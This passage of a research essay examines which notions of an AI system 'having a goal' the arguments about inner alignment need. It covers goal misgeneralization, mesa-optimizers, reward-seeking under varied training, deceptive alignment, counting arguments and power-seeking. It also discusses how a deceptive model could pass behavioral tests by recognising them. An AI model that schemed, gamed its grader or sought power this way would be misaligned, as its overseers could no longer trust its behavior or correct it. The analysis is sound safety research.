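They have similar doubts about looking for goals inside a system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Someone watching its usual behavior would say that it seeks cheese, but a researcher who decoded its internal target would find only yellowness. They also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues suggesting that mouse brains track progress through a task without needing to represent the goal explicitly. If mice generally work this way, a mouse looking for cheese might not count as having a goal under a strict search criterion.

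Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency. They adopt a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

- Someone has to draw the boundary. In Leela's case, it may or may not include the search program.
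- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables a researcher includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
- A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so an observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs but always the same output for the same input. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count.

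Abel and colleagues call these four choices a reference frame and consider the choice of frame arbitrary. They argue this philosophically and leave for later work a formal proof and the question of how to choose a frame. One option they mention is to follow Dennett and choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behavior.

The best reply to both papers is that a measurement made relative to a stated frame can still be right or wrong. A passenger at rest relative to a train may be moving at 100 kilometers per hour relative to the track, and it would be a mistake to put that second speed at 50. Once a researcher has specified the mouse's options, the utility of cheese and random guessing as the rival hypothesis, the mouse's moves determine its maximum entropy score, and her opinion of mice doesn't affect it. Abel and Richens, who both worked on *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, also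 helped prove the theorem about general agents, which is true even though it holds relative to a chosen set of states, actions and goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this reply. They don't consider existing measures fundamentally misguided, and mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. The comparison with physics is also limited, because nobody can convert a utility-fit verdict into a search verdict the way physicists convert a speed from one frame to another. The theorems about world models provide only a small part of such a conversion, from performance at many goals to knowledge of the environment.

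Still, calling these choices "arbitrary" is too strong, because they serve a purpose. The bias of Leela's network toward safe moves matters to someone who plans to run it without search, but users of the full engine can mostly ignore it. Frame-dependence also doesn't explain the unknown entries in the prediction column, which researchers could fill by choosing a rival description for each system and making the comparison.

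## Which criterion the arguments about inner alignment need

The worry about inner alignment rests on several arguments, each with a premise about what a trained model is aiming at. People who make these arguments rarely specify what would make that premise true, so matching an argument to a criterion takes some interpretation. The match matters because evidence that a network meets one criterion may support one argument but be irrelevant to another.

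### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The simplest argument has four steps:

1. In training, pursuing an unintended goal earns as much reward as pursuing the intended one.
2. Training may therefore produce a model that pursues the unintended goal.
3. In some new situation the two goals favor different actions, and the model is still competent.
4. The model then does something harmful and does it well.

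The second step uses a goal only to connect training with the new situation. That connection requires only that the model would adjust its behavior to keep reaching the unintended goal, which is the counterfactual criterion. The prediction criterion would also be enough, provided the predictions hold in the new situation. A utility function fitted to training behavior cannot distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, because both fit that behavior. Shah and colleagues deliberately defined goal misgeneralization without the assumptions about internal structure that Hubinger and colleagues make.

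Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* gives the example of an agent that learns to land a spacecraft in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. A pair of flags marks the pad, but the agent learns to rely on the color. It follows three rules. If red ground is to the left, it sets the left thruster to 45% and the right one to 50%. If red ground is to the right, it swaps those settings, and if red ground is directly below, it sets both to 35%. When someone paints a crater red and the pad blue, the agent flies competently to the crater, although it never generates or compares plans.

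Barnett points out that the lander located the red ground perfectly well, so more knowledge of the world, such as where the pad is, would not necessarily correct its behavior. Under the counterfactual criterion, the lander has the goal of reaching red ground if the test is to move the red ground, but not if the test is to swap the thrusters, because its rules would then push it away from the red. The argument requires only that the lander adjust when the red ground moves.

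More complex agents could have the same structure. Barnett imagines a list of cases that call powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems and one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines might search, but the misdirected behavior would still come from the list. Evan Hubinger replied that this is just optimization with an objective that the list determines. Barnett answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Saying that this person maximizes the probability of "doctor if heads, lawyer if tails" adds nothing to the instructions. Any deterministic policy can be described as optimal for some utility function in the same way.

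In his other reply, Hubinger accepted that simple agents can fail as the lander does, but he thought, with some uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk require optimization. The chess results modestly support this view. Networks without a search program can play at grandmaster level, but the one that Mészáros and colleagues tested on unfamiliar variants played worse than programs that search. If Hubinger is right, search helps a model stay competent in a wider range of new situations. Search would then be a likely cause of the most dangerous failures, but the argument could still hold for a model without it.

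### Why training might produce a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on varied tasks tends to produce mesa-optimizers. They give two main reasons, one based on generalization and one on compression. Their conclusion is about networks that search using a represented objective, so it is true only if the trained networks tend to meet the search criterion.

A training process that builds correct behavior directly into a network has to prepare it for every kind of situation. A network that searches can work out what to do when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Training has a total amount of optimization power P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. The network must handle N kinds of situation. Building in a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits, and training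 divides the rest equally among the N kinds. Each kind of situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses up 100 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, adding one bit of search takes 10 bits away from the specialized rules for each kind, so training does best without search. With 1,000 kinds, adding one bit of search takes away only 0.1 bits per kind, so training should put all of P into search. The two options do equally well at 100 kinds.

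Rules of thumb often apply to more than one kind of situation, but dividing by N assumes that work on one kind is useless in every other. If each rule served 50 kinds of situation, the break-even point would rise from 100 kinds to 5,000. The formula also counts all useful run-time computation as search, even in a network that solves a maze by filling in dead ends.

The compression argument starts from training's tendency to favor simple networks. A search procedure can encode a complicated policy very compactly, just as the planner is much more compact than a complete maze table. But this comparison rules out only the table. To conclude that training will produce a mesa-optimizer, we also have to assume that search is simpler than every other compact policy that works, including good heuristics. A bias toward fast computation would work against search, because at every move a planner repeats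 work that a heuristic can skip.

Both arguments also assume that a network that searches will have an objective separate from the rest of its machinery. The Sokoban network is a reason to doubt this, because it seems to compare and reject routes, but nobody has located a component that scores outcomes. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes Beren Millidge's point that full separation is inefficient, because a network with an interchangeable goal cannot specialize and has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal but might matter for another. For example, a maze network that only needs to find cheese gains little from being able to look for anything else.

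Separation makes more sense when the goal changes during training, as it does for a language model that gets a new task in every prompt. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith notes that people can work out how to do almost any task described to them, and he expects AI systems that match people on diverse tasks to have a similar all-purpose ability. But the prompt supplies the goal in such cases, so a model that can pursue whatever its prompt asks for doesn't necessarily have a fixed mesa-objective of its own.

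### Varied training and reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) also predicts that variety in training matters, but it considers any trait that training might spread instead of assuming search. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

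A toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. It divides a model's responses into those that reason about how to get reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more frequent, so it gets more practice and improves faster. Some of the improvement transfers to other environments.

Suppose that one unit of practice in an environment adds one unit of skill there, whether the skill is reward-seeking or task-specific. It also adds 0.1 units of reward-seeking skill in every other environment, but only 0.01 units of task-specific skill. With a single environment, equal practice improves both skills equally. With 101 environments and one unit of practice in each, every environment gets 1 + 100 × 0.1, or 11, units of reward-seeking skill and only 2 units of task-specific skill. In this toy model, enough variety can therefore make reward-seeking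 become dominant even if it was rare at first, provided that it either earns more reward from the start or improves quickly enough to catch up.

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of its assumptions are strong and unrealistic. For example, it assumes that learning a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. A commenter observed that arithmetic transfers well across environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might favor many kinds of general skills, only some of which would affect what a model aims at.

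*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea on features inside a language model. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to split the change in a trait's average level into a selection term, which depends on how the trait varies with reward, and a transmission term, which covers changes in the trait itself. The experimenters trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps while holding each response's trait scores fixed, so that only selection could operate. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change. This supports the general approach, but a feature can spread just because it tends to accompany successful responses, even if it has nothing to do with a goal.

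### Deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because it expects a later chance to pursue something else. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters. It must know that training is selecting it for a different objective and will modify it if it does badly. And it must expect the threat of modification to end, for example when developers deploy it.

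Good behavior in training cannot confirm or refute the hypothesis that a model is deceptive. Suppose a sincere model and a deceptive one would each respond well 99.9% of the time. Each good response is then equally likely from either model, so even a million of them leave the odds of deception unchanged. The utility-fit and prediction criteria therefore cannot test for deception if researchers apply them only to the training record.

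*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of good behavior with the wrong motive. A model notices that it could pass a coding test by writing in the expected answers, but it solves the problem properly because it reasons that the grader would probably catch the shortcut. It does exactly what its developers intended, even though it is seeking reward. Bad behavior can also occur without that motive. An agent in a boat game earned a high score by spinning around, although it had no concept of a grader.

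The word "because" in the definition makes deceptive alignment a claim about what the model would do if it had other expectations. A counterfactual test would therefore have to change the model's beliefs. The table gives the expected results for three hypothetical models that all behave well in training:

| What the model wants | It learns that the grader rewards something users dislike | It also learns that nobody will act on its score |
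|---|---|---|
| To help users | Keeps helping users | Keeps helping users |
| High scores for their own sake | Follows the grader | Still follows the grader |
| Something else, which it protects by scoring well | Follows the grader | Stops following the grader |

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues corresponds to the middle column, which cannot distinguish between the last two models. The final column could, at least in principle. "Nobody will act on its score" has to cover deployment decisions as well as training, since a deceptive model might try to score well just to get released.

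A model may not believe what experimenters want it to. Current models sometimes recognize a test, and according to OpenAI, this has already changed their scores on purely behavioral alignment evaluations. A deceptive model that suspected a test could keep behaving well under the conditions in the final column, just as a sincere one would. A change in behavior is therefore better evidence than no change, though even a change could come from the training meant to alter only the model's beliefs.

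The evidence for reward-seeking itself is also mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the approach of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its training differed from o3's, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models follow their graders.

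*Physics of RL* assumes that deceptive alignment requires reward-seeking. If so, a reliable negative result for reward-seeking would also count against deceptive alignment. One commenter disagreed, suggesting that a model with a slightly wrong aim might behave well because doing so serves that aim. Another replied that a model trying to protect its goals from training must reason about how training works, but that a model trying only to pass a safety evaluation might not need to think about reward at all.

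### Whether deception needs a separate goal

Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. The thinking of a cleanly goal-directed system divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. In a messily goal-directed system, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, so its goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to tell apart. He places people somewhere in between, because they can plan for unfamiliar tasks but also take a cookie without deciding to, or trade bonds largely by instinct.

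In a clean system, which stores its goal in a separate slot, training could make a sincere model deceptive through one small change to that slot, and all the model's abilities would immediately serve the new goal. The same conversion in a messy system might require changes to many habits and patterns of attention, so it is less plausible that training would happen to produce a deceptive goal and quickly reinforce it.

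Messiness also weakens the assumption that deceptive and sincere models perform equally well in training. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Bob will probably do the job worse despite trying his best, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. A deceptive model might have a similar handicap, but an observer could detect it only by knowing how well a sincere version of the same model would have done.

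Carlsmith thinks there is some case that scheming, his term for deceptive alignment in pursuit of power, requires cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary good behavior does. A helpful model can rely heavily on habits, but a scheming model must behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its aims, and it must be ready to stop. Similarly, AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts well enough to win games, but it would need to be much more goal-directed to win them as part of a long-term plan for power.

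A model does not seem to need a separate goal slot to be deceptive. Carlsmith's examples of people who do a job well for ulterior reasons include spies working in governments they despise, and spies presumably have minds as messy as anyone's. Its planning can also be limited to certain subjects. *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a system that might choose chess moves by explicit look-ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. A deceptive model would have to work out how its behavior affects its prospects under training and oversight, but it could do nearly everything else by habit.

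A list of cases like Barnett's could also contain one rule for training and another for deployment, which would look like deceptive alignment from outside. However, ordinary training gives no feedback on what the model does after deployment, so it gives no reason to expect the second rule to be competent and harmful. The argument for deceptive alignment does give a reason, because it attributes both the good behavior and the later change to a single aim. It therefore requires more internal structure than the argument about competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

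### Counting possible goals

Even if deceptive alignment is possible, we still need a reason to expect training to produce it. A common one is a counting argument. In the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In the version that Carlsmith discusses, a very wide range of goals could lead a model to behave well strategically, but only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well sincerely, so other things being equal, we should expect the strategic kind.

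Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function drawn at random from all those that fit the examples would get an unseen problem right only about once in 20,000 attempts. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but it generalized. Researchers have deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training seldom produces such networks.

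Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They suspect that people apply it to goals, but not to functions, because people regard a goal as something inside the network that explains its behavior. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism. On the opposite view, goal reductionism, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and talk of goals is a way of describing the resulting patterns, so it makes little sense to count goals separately from behavior.

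An equal-weight count of goals therefore needs a strict version of the search criterion, in which a network contains an objective that could vary while the rest of the network stays the same. Belrose and Pope argue that even this wouldn't be enough. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, estimates the chance that each plan would lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system searches for plans that meet a represented objective. With a large N, they expect it to find plans that exploit errors in the estimates, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but they don't expect it to blackmail the administrators into canceling all surgery.

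This is a good counterexample to the idea that an internal objective automatically becomes the goal of the whole system, but it is less convincing as a model of every mesa-optimizer, because the estimator responds to features of a written plan. A planner that accurately predicted what each plan would cause, and then counted the predicted lawsuits, would be more likely to choose a strange plan that worked. A network could meet the search criterion and resemble either system.

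Several commenters defended a different count, which gives simpler possibilities more weight. Suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits to specify and 1,024 rival goals take 20 bits each. If every extra bit halves a goal's probability, each rival is 1,024 times less likely than the intended goal, but together the rivals are as likely as it is. This count does not necessarily predict that networks fail to generalize, because simple functions, including the correct rule for addition, can receive most of the weight.

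One participant asked what counting adds to the argument when the weights matter so much. For example, many strange policies would have fitted the coin game's levels with a randomly placed coin, but a small share of such levels was enough to mostly fix the agent's behavior. Others replied that unintended goals outweigh intended ones under any reasonable weighting. Nobody in the discussion calculated such a weighting for a real training process, so the disagreement still rests largely on intuition.

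A weighted count of whole networks, grouped by what they would do in new situations, requires only the counterfactual criterion and is compatible with goal reductionism. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to equal-weight counting is strong, but it doesn't support so low a number. Refuting a bad argument for scheming doesn't show what training's actual biases favor, and they argue only briefly that those biases count against scheming.

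### Power-seeking and time horizons

The argument that capable models will seek power begins with the premise that a model acts to bring about some outcome. Resources, influence and continued operation help with many outcomes, so a model that recognizes this will pursue them, whatever outcome it aims for.

Some people have tried to derive the first premise from coherence. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana. A trader can repeat these swaps and take three cents each time around. A sufficiently intelligent agent would avoid such losses, so its choices should look as if they maximize expected utility. Rohin Shah objected that this does not make an agent goal-directed. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly the twitches it makes, and it has no use for money or influence.

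Shah argues that coherence alone does not limit what a utility function can be about. An agent that trades in circles is wasting resources if its utility function concerns future states of the world, but it may be doing what it prefers if the function covers whole histories, including its own actions. The utility-fit criterion is therefore too weak for the power-seeking argument unless it allows only utility functions over outcomes, and that restriction assumes what the argument needed to support, namely that the agent's preferences are about outcomes.

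Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence creates pressure toward goals but doesn't prove that a system has them. Training might also supply the missing premise, because reinforcement learning usually scores results, and a policy that wastes resources by going in circles will tend to score badly. This is a plausible reason to expect models to have preferences over outcomes, but it depends on how developers train them, so researchers have to test it experimentally.

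The outcome must also be far enough in the future for resources to pay off. Suppose a mouse can enter a nearby room whose food has a value somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Alternatively, it can first fetch a key that opens three such rooms, then eat the best food it finds. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.75, whichever foods the mouse likes. If fetching the key takes T extra steps and the mouse discounts later food by γ per step, the key is worth fetching when

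0.75 × γᵀ > 0.5.

With γ = 0.97, the discount factor used to train the Sokoban network, the mouse should fetch the key if doing so takes at most 13 extra steps. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 405 steps. A short horizon is therefore enough for seeking nearby resources, but not for slowly accumulating influence. Deceptive alignment needs an even longer horizon, because the model's objective must extend past the end of training. The discount factor of a learned objective may differ from the one used in training, so developers cannot guarantee a short horizon by setting γ.

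The counterfactual criterion fits this argument well, since a model that seeks resources as a means to a goal should stop seeking them when they no longer help. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a key when there was no door, but this may have been a habit, so it is poor evidence of instrumental reasoning. A habit of collecting resources could still be dangerous, but the general argument wouldn't predict it. Carlsmith says discussions of power-seeking must attribute goals to models in a sense that supports talk of strategic reasoning. He also names confusion about goal-directedness as one of his main candidates for where thinking about alignment may have gone badly wrong.

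### What a remedy needs

A remedy may require more than the argument for the danger does. Developers can sometimes correct goal misgeneralization by training on more varied data, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. They had to know which situations to vary, but they didn't have to find anything inside the network.

Reading or editing a goal requires an internal representation of it. Barnett warned that a tool for inspecting networks would fail on his lander if its designers assumed that every agent searches for a well-defined objective. An auditor who looked only for such a search might find none and wrongly declare the lander safe. Hubinger thought that a fixed list of cases would be easy to interpret. He was more concerned about an agent whose objective keeps changing in response to its own optimization, as he thought people's objectives seem to.

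A represented goal and a search are separate requirements for a remedy. Researchers could often redirect the maze network by editing a representation of the cheese's position, although they had found no search. In the Sokoban network, researchers could edit plans but had not located an objective to replace. Replacing a model's goal works only if the rest of the model pursues the new one competently, which is much more likely in a clean system than in a messy one. Other edits can improve behavior without establishing what the model's goal is. For example, researchers made Leela's policy network bolder without knowing whether they had changed a preference or a belief.

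If a model is deceptively aligned, more training on observed behavior may not help, because the model already behaves well whenever it thinks its behavior could lead developers to modify it. Developers would then depend more on tests that change its beliefs and on methods that examine its internals. The table matches each argument and two kinds of remedy to the criteria. These matches are inferences from the premises, and no experiment has tested them.

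| Argument or remedy | Utility fit | Prediction | Counterfactual | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | Not enough, since both goals fit training | Enough if predictions hold in new situations | Enough | Not needed, but may make competence extend further |
| Training favors mesa-optimizers | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Needed, with a represented objective |
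| Deceptive alignment | Not enough | Not enough if based only on training behavior | Needed, for changed beliefs about training and oversight | Some reasoning about consequences needed, but not a separate goal slot |
| Equal-weight count of goals | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Needed, with an objective that can vary independently |
| Weighted count of networks | Not enough | Enough if it covers new situations | Enough | Not needed |
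| Power-seeking | Not enough unless utility depends only on outcomes | Enough if it predicts steps toward distant outcomes | Enough, for changes in what resources make possible | Not needed, but would make it more likely |
| Remedy: training on more varied situations | Not needed | Helps choose which situations to add | Helps check the result | Not needed |
| Remedy: reading or editing a goal | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | A represented goal needed, but not a search |
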